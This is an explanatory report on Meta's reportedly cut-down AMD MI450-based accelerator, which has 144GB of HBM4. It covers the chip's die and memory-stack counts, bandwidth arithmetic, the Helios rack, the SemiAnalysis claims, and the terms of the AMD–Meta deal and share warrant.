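# Meta's reported custom AMD MI400 accelerator with 144GB of HBM4

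## Background: accelerators, memory stacks and AMD's MI400 series

In July 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, will receive its own cut-down version of AMD's newest AI chip. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) reports that the Meta version has half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks of the standard product. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, a Tom's Hardware article drawing on SemiAnalysis, puts the Meta version's memory at 144GB, a third of the usual 432GB. AMD and Meta have confirmed that a custom chip exists, but not its specifications.

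Accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. The industry also calls them GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they grew out of graphics hardware. AMD sells its accelerators under the Instinct brand.

### Inside the package

An AMD accelerator is a package of smaller pieces of silicon, called dies, that the manufacturer makes separately and then joins. The standard chip, the MI455X, has eight compute dies, which do the arithmetic. These sit on top of two much larger base dies, which hold a shared cache (a small, fast memory close to the processors) and the circuits that control the main memory. Two more dies handle the package's external connections, including the links to other accelerators. Twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, line the edges. According to AMD's white paper on the design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the compute dies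 on its 2nm process and the other logic dies on an older 3nm process. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a second SemiAnalysis article, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) count a total of 3,470 square millimeters of logic silicon, which they say is far more than any other company was shipping in one package.

The layout is nearly symmetrical. Each base die carries four of the compute dies and, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, connects to six of the memory stacks. A fast internal link lets software treat the two halves as one chip. For Meta's version, Shan and colleagues report four compute dies and six stacks, the same as one half of the standard chip. AMD may be building the custom part around a single base die, though this is inferred from the counts.

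Peak computing speed depends on the number of compute dies. Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, count 32 active processing blocks on each die. Each block can perform 65,536 operations per clock cycle on 4-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 2.4 billion cycles per second, so the eight dies together peak at about 40.3 petaflops (million billion operations per second). At FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI work, the rate is half as high, and AMD lists it as 20.1 petaflops. Each compute die contributes about 2.5 petaflops at FP8, so a package with fewer dies loses peak speed in proportion if the clock stays the same. These theoretical maximums assume that every block is busy on every cycle, which real programs do not achieve.

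### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies with a very wide connection to the silicon beside it. Two of its properties matter for AI work. Capacity is the amount of data that the memory can hold, and so limits how large a model fits on the chip. Bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can read from that memory each second, and often limits how fast the model runs. The two depend on partly different features of the hardware:

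- Capacity = number of stacks × layers per stack × gigabytes per layer
- Bandwidth = number of stacks × data pins per stack × speed of each pin

Each layer of the memory AMD uses holds 3GB. Engineers call a stack of twelve layers "12-Hi" and a stack of eight "8-Hi". A 12-Hi stack therefore holds 36GB, and the twelve stacks of an MI455X hold 432GB. Each stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data pins, twice as many as its predecessor. ServeTheHome puts the speed of each pin on the MI455X at roughly 7.6 gigabits per second. At that speed, and with eight bits to the byte, the 24,576 pins in twelve stacks deliver about 23.3 terabytes per second (TB/s).

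Because the number of layers appears only in the capacity formula, a shorter stack holds less data but delivers it just as fast, as long as its pins run at the same speed. Two changes account for the reported chip's capacity. Going from twelve stacks to six halves both capacity and bandwidth, leaving 216GB of memory. Replacing the 12-Hi stacks with 8-Hi ones then cuts capacity by a third, to 144GB, without reducing bandwidth further.

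The MI455X, its predecessor and its main rival, Nvidia's Rubin, show how far the two quantities can diverge. The figures below come from AMD, ServeTheHome and Shan and colleagues, except the 2025 pin speed, which follows from the bandwidth AMD advertised at the time.

| Accelerator | Stacks | Pins per stack | Speed per pin | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X (previous generation) | 8 | 1,024 | 8 Gb/s | 288GB | 8 TB/s |
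| AMD MI455X, as advertised in 2025 | 12 | 2,048 | about 6.4 Gb/s | 432GB | 19.6 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X, as launched in 2026 | 12 | 2,048 | about 7.6 Gb/s | 432GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 2,048 | about 10.7 Gb/s | 288GB | 22 TB/s |

Rubin has a third less memory than the MI455X but almost the same bandwidth, because Nvidia runs fewer pins much faster. The MI455X uses more pins, which run slightly slower than those of the MI355X. AMD therefore has to route nearly 25,000 connections inside the package, while Nvidia needs a higher grade of memory. Shan and colleagues report that memory suppliers had to rework their HBM4 to reach Nvidia's target, which limited Rubin's supply for a time.

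### Why sources disagree about the MI455X's bandwidth

Older pages list the standard chip's memory bandwidth as 19.6 TB/s instead of 23.3 TB/s. The lower figure came from AMD, which in 2025 advertised up to 432GB of HBM4 and 19.6 TB/s for each accelerator. Tom's Hardware still used that figure in its July 2026 story about Meta's chip, published a day before the launch date AMD gives for the MI455X.

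AMD lists a memory bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s on its current product page and in its white paper and specification table. Shan and colleagues describe this as a slight upgrade over what AMD had advertised a year earlier. Bandwidth depends on the speed of each pin as well as the number of stacks and the width of their connections. Since the capacity stayed at 432GB, AMD probably raised the pin speed by about 19%.

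AMD's figures for a whole rack also confirm the higher bandwidth number for the chip as launched. The company gives 1.67 petabytes per second for 72 accelerators, or about 23.2 TB/s each. At the older rate of 19.6 TB/s, the total would be only 1.41 petabytes per second. If Meta's custom part runs its memory at the same speed as the standard one, a bandwidth estimate for it that starts from 19.6 TB/s will be roughly a sixth too low.

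### The Helios rack

AMD designed the MI455X to work in a rack called Helios, in which 72 accelerators act as one large machine. AMD says the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X accelerators and one EPYC "Venice" processor. The EPYC is a CPU, a general-purpose processor that prepares data, manages storage and coordinates the accelerators. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* adds that the Venice in each tray has 96 cores and 1TB of ordinary server memory, and that Nvidia pairs four accelerators with two CPUs.

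With one 96-core CPU for every four accelerators, each MI455X has the equivalent of 24 CPU cores. If Meta keeps the same tray but puts half as many compute dies in each package, the CPU capacity per unit of accelerator compute doubles. According to SemiAnalysis, the purpose of the custom design is to raise this ratio.

Six switch trays, each with two network switches, sit between the two groups of compute trays. All 12 switches connect directly to all 72 accelerators, so data crosses only one switch on the way from any accelerator to any other. These connections form the scale-up network, the main advance over AMD's previous generation, in which only eight accelerators shared such a connection. The links carry 3.6 TB/s per accelerator, or 1.8 TB/s in each direction. The one-way rate is about a thirteenth of the rate at which an MI455X reads its own memory, so pooling memory across accelerators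 makes larger models possible, but reading another accelerator's memory is much slower than reading local memory.

A full rack has 31TB of HBM4 and a peak of about 1.4 exaflops at FP8. The rack is liquid-cooled and draws more than 245 kilowatts, according to ServeTheHome. AMD has not disclosed a power figure for the accelerator alone, but ServeTheHome estimates it at more than 2 kilowatts.

Helios is a reference design, a blueprint that AMD publishes for manufacturers and large customers to adapt. Meta contributed to it from the start, since the rack follows Open Rack Wide, a double-width format that Meta introduced through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for shared hardware designs. The hardware had reached Meta's data centers by late October 2026, when *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) quoted AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying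 that Helios was "now running at Meta".

### MI400, MI450, MI450X, MI455X and MI430X

AMD's product names have shifted since 2025, and the same label can refer to different chips depending on the date of the page.

In its launch notice, AMD (2026) listed two chips in the MI400 series: the MI455X, for the largest AI models, and the MI430X, for scientific computing and "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country keeps under its own control. Both have 432GB of memory, but the MI430X is far faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, with a peak of 288 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) against about 5 for the MI455X. AMD expects the MI430X in 2027. Some earlier coverage used "MI400" for a single chip. The "MI400" that Wccftech described in 2025, with 432GB and 20 petaflops at FP8, was the part AMD later launched as the MI455X.

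MI450 was AMD's earlier name for this generation of accelerators, and it still appears in descriptions of Meta's chip. Fierce Network's *Meta strikes deal to deploy 6GW of AMD GPUs* reported that the first deployment under the agreement would use a custom accelerator "based on the MI450 architecture". In July 2026, AMD still wrote of a custom MI450-based GPU for Meta, although the standard product was by then called the MI455X. Meta's part has no public model number, so "the custom MI450" is its clearest short name.

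MI450X is the most confusing of the labels because it has referred to two different products. Ma and colleagues used it for the full standard chip, with all twelve stacks. Three days later, their colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the same chip the MI455X. The name MI450X has since been used for a separate product. In November, Peddie's *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (2026) introduced it as an addition to the series that "trims memory, keeps Helios throughput". Digital Citizen's *AMD Instinct MI455X Brings 432GB of HBM4 and 40 PFLOPs* also lists it alongside the MI455X as a part for training and running AI models. This newer MI450X seems unlikely to be Meta's chip under a new name, although both have less memory, because the custom MI450 reportedly also loses half its compute dies, which is hard to reconcile with unchanged throughput.

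### Recommendation models and large language models

SemiAnalysis describes the custom MI450 as a chip for recommendation models and a poor one for large language models (LLMs), which use hardware quite differently. A recommendation model predicts how likely a user is to respond to a particular post or ad, and services such as Facebook use those predictions to rank what the user sees. Much of its data sits in embedding tables, large lookup tables with a list of numbers for each user, post or ad, from which the model makes small, scattered reads. Recommendation systems also need a lot of CPU processing, according to Ma and colleagues. An LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to AMD, each token from the largest models takes trillions of computations and hundreds of billions of memory requests. A model with a trillion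 parameters at one byte each occupies 1,000GB, more than two MI455X packages can hold, before counting the working memory for each conversation. Many recent LLMs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the reading but not the storage, because the next token may need a different fraction. Operators therefore spread an LLM across many accelerators and depend heavily on the capacity, bandwidth and links of the whole group. Meta makes a similar distinction among its own chips. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* describes the MTIA 300 as a chip for ranking and recommendation, and the later MTIA 450 and 500 as chips for running generative models.

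## What SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026

Little was public about Meta's custom chip before July. According to Techzine's *Meta to deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs for AI infrastructure*, which covered the February agreement between AMD and Meta, it was unclear how the chip differed from the normal MI450. On July 22, SemiAnalysis reported how it differed, in an article mainly about Meta's management.

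Ma and colleagues argue that Meta's infrastructure organization, which selects and designs the company's servers, keeps paying for unusual hardware that suits one team but burdens others. They partly blame a six-month review cycle in which Meta cuts the bottom 10% to 15% of staff, which they think rewards quick, visible projects over long-term planning. Their examples include the AMD chip, the acquisition of the chip startup Rivos, and two customized Nvidia servers, Grand Teton and Ariel.

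### The hardware claims

Ma and colleagues stated as fact that Meta's chip has less compute silicon, fewer memory stacks and fewer layers in each stack. Shan and colleagues gave the exact counts three days later. Ma and colleagues were more cautious about the package's external input/output (I/O) connections, writing "we assume" that these stay the same because Meta's version of the Helios rack has the same number of switches.

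| Feature | Standard MI455X | Custom MI450 | Basis for the custom figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8 | 4 | SemiAnalysis states it as fact |
| HBM4 stacks | 12 | 6 | SemiAnalysis states it as fact |
| Layers per stack | 12 | 8 | SemiAnalysis states it as fact |
| Memory capacity | 432GB | 144GB | Tom's Hardware credits SemiAnalysis; the stack counts give the same total |
| Scale-up links, each way | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | SemiAnalysis assumes no change |

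The free part of the July 22 article doesn't give the total memory in gigabytes. Tom's Hardware credited the 144GB figure to SemiAnalysis the same day. 金融界's *算力减半显存缩至1/3，Meta定制AMD MI450X遭SemiAnalysis直指团队文化问题* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, in effect does so too by listing six stacks of 24GB each. Both outlets also credit SemiAnalysis with the view that the design gives recommendation systems more memory bandwidth for the money, and Tom's Hardware quotes the phrase "significant decreases in compute". Neither the view nor the phrase is in the free text, so the outlets probably had other SemiAnalysis material, such as a social media post. Either way, the capacity follows from the stack counts and is as reliable as they are.

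The second article seems to weaken the assumption about I/O. Shan and colleagues write that a standard Helios rack has twelve switches that can each carry 102.4 terabits per second, but that Meta's version will have six switches of 51.2 terabits per second. If those six replace the standard twelve, the rack has a quarter of the switching capacity. Each of the 72 accelerators would then get about 0.5 TB/s in each direction, compared with 1.8 TB/s in the standard rack.

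The passage could also mean that the scale-up network is unchanged. Shan and colleagues add that Meta will move the power supplies to a separate rack, which would free space for six extra switches, perhaps to connect the rack to the rest of the data center. It is unclear from their description which reading is right, and the difference is large enough that any estimate of how well the custom chips work together should treat the link speed as unknown.

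### The recommendation teams and TBD Lab

According to Ma and colleagues, the infrastructure teams responsible for recommendation systems chose this configuration to get more CPU power per unit of accelerator compute, as Meta had done with Ariel. They chose it before Meta formed TBD Lab, the group inside Meta Superintelligence Labs that builds its frontier models, or before the lab could influence the decision. On this account, the lab inherited a chip designed around Meta's established business. Ma and colleagues do not date the decision or name anyone who made it.

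SemiAnalysis reports that TBD Lab has "no interest" in the custom chip and would much rather have Nvidia's Rubin, because a rack of the custom chips would have far less compute and memory. Shan and colleagues list peak FP8 performance of 20 petaflops for AMD's standard MI455X and 17.5 for Rubin, and the MI455X also has 50% more memory than Rubin. The custom chip loses both advantages because it has half the compute dies and a third of the memory of the MI455X. Ma and colleagues think outside customers would not want the chip either, which is a concern for Meta because it plans to sell computing capacity to other companies.

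TBD Lab may have reasons besides the chip's size to prefer Nvidia. Shan and colleagues describe a slow start to Helios production and reliability problems with the backplane, the copper cabling that links the accelerators to the switches. They expect Rubin systems to run models at scale before Helios systems do. They also found that AMD's software for the new chip did not yet support spreading the parts of one model across many accelerators, an important method of serving the largest LLMs. These problems also affect the standard MI455X, so access to the full chip would not necessarily persuade the lab to choose AMD. Ma and colleagues predict only that TBD Lab "would actually consider" AMD if it could have the normal version.

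They nevertheless urge AMD to go directly to TBD Lab and make sure it gets the standard part, warning that AMD will otherwise lose most of its potential sales at Meta. They call their article a "public outcry". They write that the recommendation teams had already made the decision, but also describe what will happen "if the half MI450 design is chosen", so it is unclear how final they believed the order was. The appeal would make little sense unless they thought Meta could still change at least some of its order.

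Ma and colleagues also accuse the infrastructure teams of ignoring Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They say he issued an "edict" that new systems must work for the entire business, including generative AI and the core ranking and recommendation systems. A chip that handles recommendations well and LLMs badly would break that rule if it applies to each system, but not if it applies to Meta's hardware as a whole. The first reading fits their paraphrase better, but they do not quote the order. They also do not say when Zuckerberg gave it, and if the teams had already settled on the chip by then, they could hardly have been ignoring him.

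Ma and colleagues say Meta chooses hardware largely by comparing the total cost of ownership of Nvidia, AMD and in-house systems across a range of workloads, including recommendation and generative AI. If Meta followed this process, someone there compared the custom MI450 with the alternatives and found a case for it, so the choice may not have been careless. Ma and colleagues do not describe that comparison, so readers cannot tell whether Meta's teams made a mistake in the analysis or gave recommendation work more weight than SemiAnalysis would.

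### The July 25 follow-up

The second article, which covers AMD's hardware and software more broadly, repeats the criticism of Meta's chip in largely the same words. Myron Xie is an author of both articles, so the repetition shows that SemiAnalysis stood by its account but does not add a second source.

Shan and colleagues also claim that most of Meta's orders for this generation of AMD accelerators are for the cut-down version, which makes the choice much more important than a small specialized purchase would be. They don't say how many chips Meta ordered, and "most" could refer to the orders it had placed by July or to everything it plans to buy. This matters because the agreement covers 6 gigawatts of accelerators over five years, according to Tom's Hardware, and could extend to later AMD generations. Meta could fill most of its early orders with the custom chip and still buy mainly standard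 ones overall.

Shan and colleagues also reported that, after the first article appeared, Zuckerberg had begun "rapidly exploring changes" to the infrastructure organization's strategy and culture. They take this as a reason for hope, but they do not say that he had reopened the AMD order.

### Whether Meta changed the order

No report published by early December 2026 appears to establish whether Meta kept the custom design or switched to the standard one, and the hardware news since July is compatible with either. On AMD's third-quarter earnings call in early November, chief executive Lisa Su said that volume shipments of the MI455X had begun in the third quarter and that the first Helios racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. In her reported remarks, she did not distinguish Meta's version from the others. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026),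 a Korean news report on the same results, cites Reuters as saying that Meta was testing early systems. If Meta was still at that stage, it had probably received only a small part of its order, and the design of those first racks would be weak evidence about the rest.

AMD's launch of the separate MI450X on November 12 does not settle the matter either. Peddie describes it as a second option for Helios buyers in general, with 288GB of memory in eight stacks, twice the capacity reported for Meta's chip. AMD has not published a price or availability date. Meta could buy some, but the launch is not evidence that it has.

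Quasim (2026), in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down*, reported in November that Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, would leave in 2027 after 17 years at the company and that Dave Brown would replace him. EconoTimes reported in *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026) that Janardhan will help with the transition through the first quarter of 2027. This fits SemiAnalysis's report that Zuckerberg was considering changes to the infrastructure organization. Still, executives leave for many reasons, and a leadership change four months later is weak evidence about a chip order.

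### How well sourced the claims are

Ma and colleagues attribute some of their claims about the Rivos acquisition to former Meta chip employees. For the AMD chip, they cite Su, who confirmed on AMD's first-quarter earnings call that Meta would get a custom GPU based on the MI450. They give no source, named or anonymous, for the specifications or TBD Lab's position. Shan and colleagues' passage on Meta cites only the first article. Readers therefore have to rely on SemiAnalysis's general access to the industry, which seems considerable. Shan and colleagues mention checks with suppliers and say that Su has taken calls from the firm and acted on many of its suggestions.

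SemiAnalysis's die and memory stack counts are easier to trust than its claim that most of Meta's orders are for the custom version. Suppliers, engineers and server builders would all need to know the counts, and anyone with access to the finished package could check them. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial reason to get them right, because it sells a data service called the Accelerator Model, which tracks chip designs and expected volumes, and errors of this kind would damage the product. The mix of Meta's orders is also the sort of information the service sells, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

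The account of what TBD Lab wants is less certain. It concerns opinions inside a company that Ma and colleagues call "extremely political", and people on one side of a hardware dispute have a motive to talk to the press. Neither article quotes anyone from TBD Lab or gives the recommendation teams' side. The lab's reported position is plausible, because a group building LLMs would want more memory and compute per chip, but it could be one faction's view or a negotiating stance.

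SemiAnalysis also had an interest in the story. Both articles promote its Accelerator Model, and accusing a company of a disastrous decision helps draw attention to that product. The firm was also openly trying to change the outcome. Shan and colleagues describe it as a heavy user of AMD's software and the leading reporter of its bugs, and they give AMD detailed advice on how to compete. These interests are a reason to discount words such as "terrible" and "gimped", which both articles apply to the chip, but they don't make the specifications less credible.

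Ma and colleagues say SemiAnalysis had been telling its Accelerator Model subscribers about the custom chip for "many months" before July. That could be a sign of good sources if SemiAnalysis knew of the chip before AMD and Meta announced a custom GPU in February, or had the die and stack counts early. Only the subscriber archive could show whether it did.

Both articles continue behind a paywall. The paid part of the first covers Meta's data-center networking and ways to fix the culture of its infrastructure teams. The paid part of the second covers the cost of owning and running Helios racks, including the effect of the AMD stock that Meta and OpenAI can earn by buying them. The main argument about the chip is free to read, but the free text does not include a cost calculation for the custom MI450, although Ma and colleagues assert that the standard version would give Meta more cost-effective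 infrastructure.

### How the press relayed the report

Tom's Hardware published the fullest English-language account on July 22. It credits the specifications to SemiAnalysis, adds the condition "if the report is accurate" and cites no source of its own. Much of the rest is its own reasoning, including the argument that the smaller chip should be cheaper to make and use less power, but that Meta would find it harder to reassign to LLM work if its needs changed. The article also gives more weight to the possible savings than SemiAnalysis does, so it is not a reliable summary of the original.

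The article's headline says the chips are for "select workloads", meaning that they will run recommendation systems instead of a broad range of AI models. Read alone, the headline could suggest that Meta is buying only a few of them. But the phrase is compatible with Shan and colleagues' claim about "most" orders, which concerns how many Meta is buying, because a chip with one main use can still make up most of an order if that use is large enough.

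金融界 attributes its details to SemiAnalysis, but its article ends with a notice that AI generated the text from third-party data. *Meta Reportedly Customizes AMD MI450 GPU for Recommendation Systems*, an unsigned web summary, repeats the die counts and memory figures, qualified with "reportedly", but doesn't mention SemiAnalysis and has an empty reference list. No outlet appears to have confirmed the specifications independently, so the evidence for them still comes from SemiAnalysis, though a reader could mistake these reports for separate confirmations.

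## What AMD and Meta have said on the record

AMD and Meta announced the custom chip in February 2026, five months before SemiAnalysis described it, and have discussed it several times since. None of the statements below includes its die count, memory capacity or speed, but AMD executives told investors how the company designed the chip and how much hardware Meta had committed to buy. Readers can partly check SemiAnalysis's report against these remarks.

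### The February agreement

On February 24, AMD and Meta announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators across several product generations. AI companies often measure large orders by the power the equipment needs rather than the number of chips. ServeTheHome lists a standard Helios rack at 245 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would run about 4,000 racks, or 290,000 accelerators, not counting cooling and other overheads.

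AMD (2026) said in its press release that the first deployment would use a custom Instinct GPU based on the MI450 architecture, in Helios racks with Venice processors, and that shipments would begin in the second half of 2026. According to AMD's published transcript of an investor call that morning, Lisa Su said that Meta had committed to the first gigawatt. When an analyst asked whether Meta could opt out of the rest, Su described a five-year agreement and good visibility into Meta's near-term plans, but did not mention any obligation to buy the other five gigawatts.

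AMD's regulatory filing on the deal, reproduced by the financial site Boardroom Alpha, describes Meta's commitment to the first gigawatt as binding. AMD had assigned the custom chip to that gigawatt, the only one Meta was bound to buy, which lends some support to Shan and colleagues' claim that most of Meta's orders for this generation are for the cut-down version. But the filing refers to "certain AMD Instinct GPU products", which is broad enough that Meta might be able to take some standard chips instead.

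Meta did not mention the custom chip in its own announcement. It described the agreement as part of a "portfolio-based approach" that combines hardware from several suppliers with its in-house MTIA chips. However, AMD's release was issued jointly and included a Meta press contact and a quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, so Meta presumably approved its description of a custom GPU.

### How AMD described the chip to investors

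On the February call, an analyst from Barclays asked what "custom" meant in practice. Su answered that the companies had started with Meta's needs, including its "highest volume workloads", and designed the hardware around them. She said AMD could combine its dies in different ways to change the product's performance. The changes for Meta extended to the circuit board and the whole system, which fits Shan and colleagues' report that Meta will have its own version of the Helios rack.

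Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, then added that the custom chip needed no additional tape-out, the step in which a chip designer sends a finished design to the factory. Each new tape-out takes a lot of time and money. If AMD did not need another, it must be building Meta's chip from dies it had already designed for other products. It could still vary the number of dies and memory stacks, and the height of each stack.

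These are the changes that SemiAnalysis reported, so Hu's remark makes its account more believable. The remark rules out, for example, a chip with new circuits designed for recommendation models. It does not confirm the reported counts, since AMD could have kept all eight compute dies and changed only the memory.

Other remarks on the call also suggest that the chip is a modest variation on the standard product. Hu called it "just another variant of MI450" and said it would add very little to AMD's operating expenses. Su said that at least 95% of the software work would carry over to other AMD customers. She also distinguished the project from a full ASIC, a chip designed from scratch for one purpose, which takes much longer to develop.

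Su's remark that the two companies had looked for ways to "enhance the base standard product" fits less well with a cut-down chip, since few people would call removing half the compute dies and two-thirds of the memory an enhancement. She may have meant that the whole system would suit Meta better, or she may have been promoting the deal. She did not specify the workloads. Recommendation is plausibly Meta's highest-volume work, because Meta's services rank posts and ads whenever people open them, but her description could also cover a heavily used chatbot.

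Describing the negotiations, Su told analysts that she and Zuckerberg had spent a good amount of time together aligning AMD's product plans with Meta's next generation of infrastructure. Her account is some evidence against the story that infrastructure teams acted against Zuckerberg's wishes. He may never have discussed the number of dies or memory stacks, but he was evidently involved in the partnership that produced the chip.

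Ma and colleagues were concerned that outside customers would not want the chip. When an analyst noted that Meta, unlike other companies of its size, had no cloud business serving third parties, Su replied that the agreement was for Meta's own workloads. If Meta settled on the design when it expected to be the only user, the chip's appeal to other companies would have mattered little. Meta's later plan to sell computing capacity makes any lack of outside demand a larger drawback.

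### The warrant

As part of the agreement, AMD gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. Fortune (2026) reported that it covers up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each, so Meta would pay $1.6 million for all of them. Those shares amount to about 10% of the company, according to Fintool, a financial research site. At AMD's closing price of $196.60 the day before the announcement, the full warrant would be worth about $31 billion.

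Meta has to earn the shares in stages, called tranches, and AMD set three kinds of condition:

- **Purchases:** The first tranche vests, or becomes available, when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt. The others vest as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts.
- **Share price:** AMD's stock must also reach certain prices. On the call, Hu gave only the threshold for the final tranche, $600, about three times the price before the deal.
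- **Milestones:** Meta must meet technical and commercial milestones before it can use the warrant. AMD did not say what they were.

ICTbusiness, a technology news site, reports that the warrant expires in February 2031. Meta therefore has about five years to qualify for the shares and buy them.

The arrangement works as a rebate paid in stock. At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rebate would then be about 105% of Meta's spending, so Meta would receive more in AMD shares than it had spent. If SemiAnalysis is comparing the whole warrant with the whole order, its estimate implies purchases of about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt.

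AMD has not confirmed a price that low. Hu said only that the company expected "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". At $20 billion per gigawatt the rebate would be 80%, and at $30 billion it would be 53%. All of these rebate figures assume that Meta buys the full 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches $600, which is the best case for Meta.

Analysts on the call questioned whether AMD was giving away too much. Vivek Arya of Bank of America estimated the stock's value at roughly $30 billion and AMD's profit from the deal at $30 billion to $35 billion. He asked why a good product needed such an incentive. Su replied that the deal would raise AMD's earnings per share and that working closely with Meta would improve AMD's later products and software. The warrant also gives Meta a reason to keep buying from AMD even if some of its teams prefer Nvidia.

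### How a smaller chip counts toward the warrant

The warrant could also affect which AMD chip Meta prefers, depending on how the companies count purchases. Meta's initial commitment is for a "gigawatt equivalent" of AMD accelerators, according to the filing text reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. AMD's release also gives the vesting milestones in gigawatts, so the number of chips Meta buys does not by itself determine how many shares it earns.

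The word "equivalent" suggests that the contract converts chips into gigawatts by a formula, which AMD did not give in its release or on the call. If the formula uses the power each chip actually draws, a chip that draws half as much counts half as much, so Meta would have to buy twice as many to earn the same shares and would gain no automatic advantage from choosing the smaller chip. If the contract instead gives every accelerator or rack the same value, Meta could reach each milestone with smaller, presumably cheaper hardware.

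Even a formula based on actual power could favor the custom chip. The number of shares depends on gigawatts rather than spending, so Meta would get more stock per dollar by buying hardware that costs less per watt. AMD has not published the custom chip's power or price, so it is unclear whether this incentive exists or how strong it would be.

The filing also allows Meta to buy through authorized third parties. Those purchases count toward the warrant only if they are solely for the benefit of Meta or its affiliates.

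### The case for a mixed fleet

Su confirmed the custom GPU again on AMD's first-quarter earnings call in May, according to Ma and colleagues. She and Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, made a fuller case for specialized hardware in a conversation at AMD's Advancing AI conference in July. The conference ended on July 23, the day after SemiAnalysis published its report. AMD's written account of the conversation does not mention the report or address its claims.

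In that account, AMD says that training, inference, recommendation and AI agents place different demands on hardware. A mixed fleet lets Meta match the equipment to each kind of work while keeping all of it busy. A chip with more compute or memory than a program can use wastes money, and at Meta's scale even a small saving per chip adds up. Meta had given another reason in February, saying that buying from several suppliers makes its infrastructure more resilient.

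The argument depends on how predictable Meta's needs are. Specialized chips stay busy only while there is enough of the work they suit. In her conference keynote, transcribed as *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Su said that no single chip suits every purpose, but that GPUs would keep most of the accelerator market because AI workloads were still changing and programmable chips could adapt. Meta's custom part is still a programmable GPU, so new software can change what it computes, but its balance of compute and memory is fixed when it is made.

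According to Ma and colleagues, Zuckerberg ordered that new systems must work for Meta's entire business. Because Meta's head of infrastructure was publicly promoting specialized hardware, the order seems more likely to have meant that the fleet as a whole must serve the entire business than that each system must. However, public statements are not evidence of what Zuckerberg told his staff.

AMD also wrote that the balance between CPU and GPU performance was becoming more important. This partly matches SemiAnalysis's explanation that Meta's teams wanted more CPU power per unit of accelerator compute. But AMD was writing about AI agents, which use CPUs to run code and operate software tools, and SemiAnalysis about recommendation systems. A higher ratio of CPU power to accelerator compute could help with both, so Meta may have had more than one reason to want it.

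The evidence that Meta uses AMD hardware for recommendation is firmer. AMD said in July that the partnership had expanded into training with the previous generation, the MI350 series, and that this included training recommendation and ranking models. *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a later AMD release, adds that the companies used the MI350X to optimize recommendation models and improve the software they run on. Meta's recommendation teams would therefore have had experience with AMD's products, and a chip adapted to their needs would be a natural next step.

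### Helios at Meta, July to December

AMD gave its most detailed update on October 27, when it announced that the first Helios systems were installed at Meta and that it would invest $1 billion in Meta's shares. The table lists that announcement with AMD's other statements about delivery. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) also gives the July shipping schedule. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) quotes Su's remarks from the third-quarter earnings call in November.

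| Date in 2026 | What AMD said | Chip in Meta's racks |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Standard and custom chips will both begin production shipments in the second half of the year | Custom, for the first gigawatt |
| July | Meta has early access to Helios and is testing it | Not stated; custom GPU planned |
| July 23 | Helios is in full production, with shipments from the end of the third quarter | Not stated |
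| August 4 | Helios is beginning to ramp up | Not stated |
| October 27 | Meta has installed its first Helios systems and is testing them | Not stated; custom GPU planned |
| November 3 | The MI455X is shipping in volume, and Meta is among the customers whose first racks are online | Not stated directly |

The August entry is from the second-quarter results, where AMD (2026) quoted Su on the company's prospects for the rest of the year. The later updates do not specify whether Meta's installed systems contain the custom chip or the standard one.

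AMD's wording gives some reason to suspect that Meta's first racks use the standard chip, the MI455X. According to Dina, AMD said in October that Meta will deploy a custom GPU, although the first Helios systems were already there. In November, Su mentioned volume shipments of the MI455X and Meta's first racks in the same sentence. Meta could sensibly test the rack and its software with standard chips before the custom ones arrived, especially if nearly all the software is shared. However, Su may have been using the standard chip's name for the whole product family, and AMD originally planned to begin with the custom version.

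Neither possibility would show that Meta has changed its order. AMD still described the custom GPU as a future deployment three months after SemiAnalysis urged the companies to reconsider, which suggests that Meta had not canceled the project by late October. Meta could still have changed the chip's specifications or the number it planned to buy.

The scale of the deployment is just as uncertain. In *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (2026), Lilly reports that Su said the companies were building and deploying infrastructure at gigawatt scale. But according to EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026), AMD did not say how many systems were already installed or give a date for wider deployment. Dina quotes the company as expecting wider deployment "in the near future". On the November call, an analyst referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. That figure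 covered all of AMD's customers, and Kovar does not report a separate figure for Meta.

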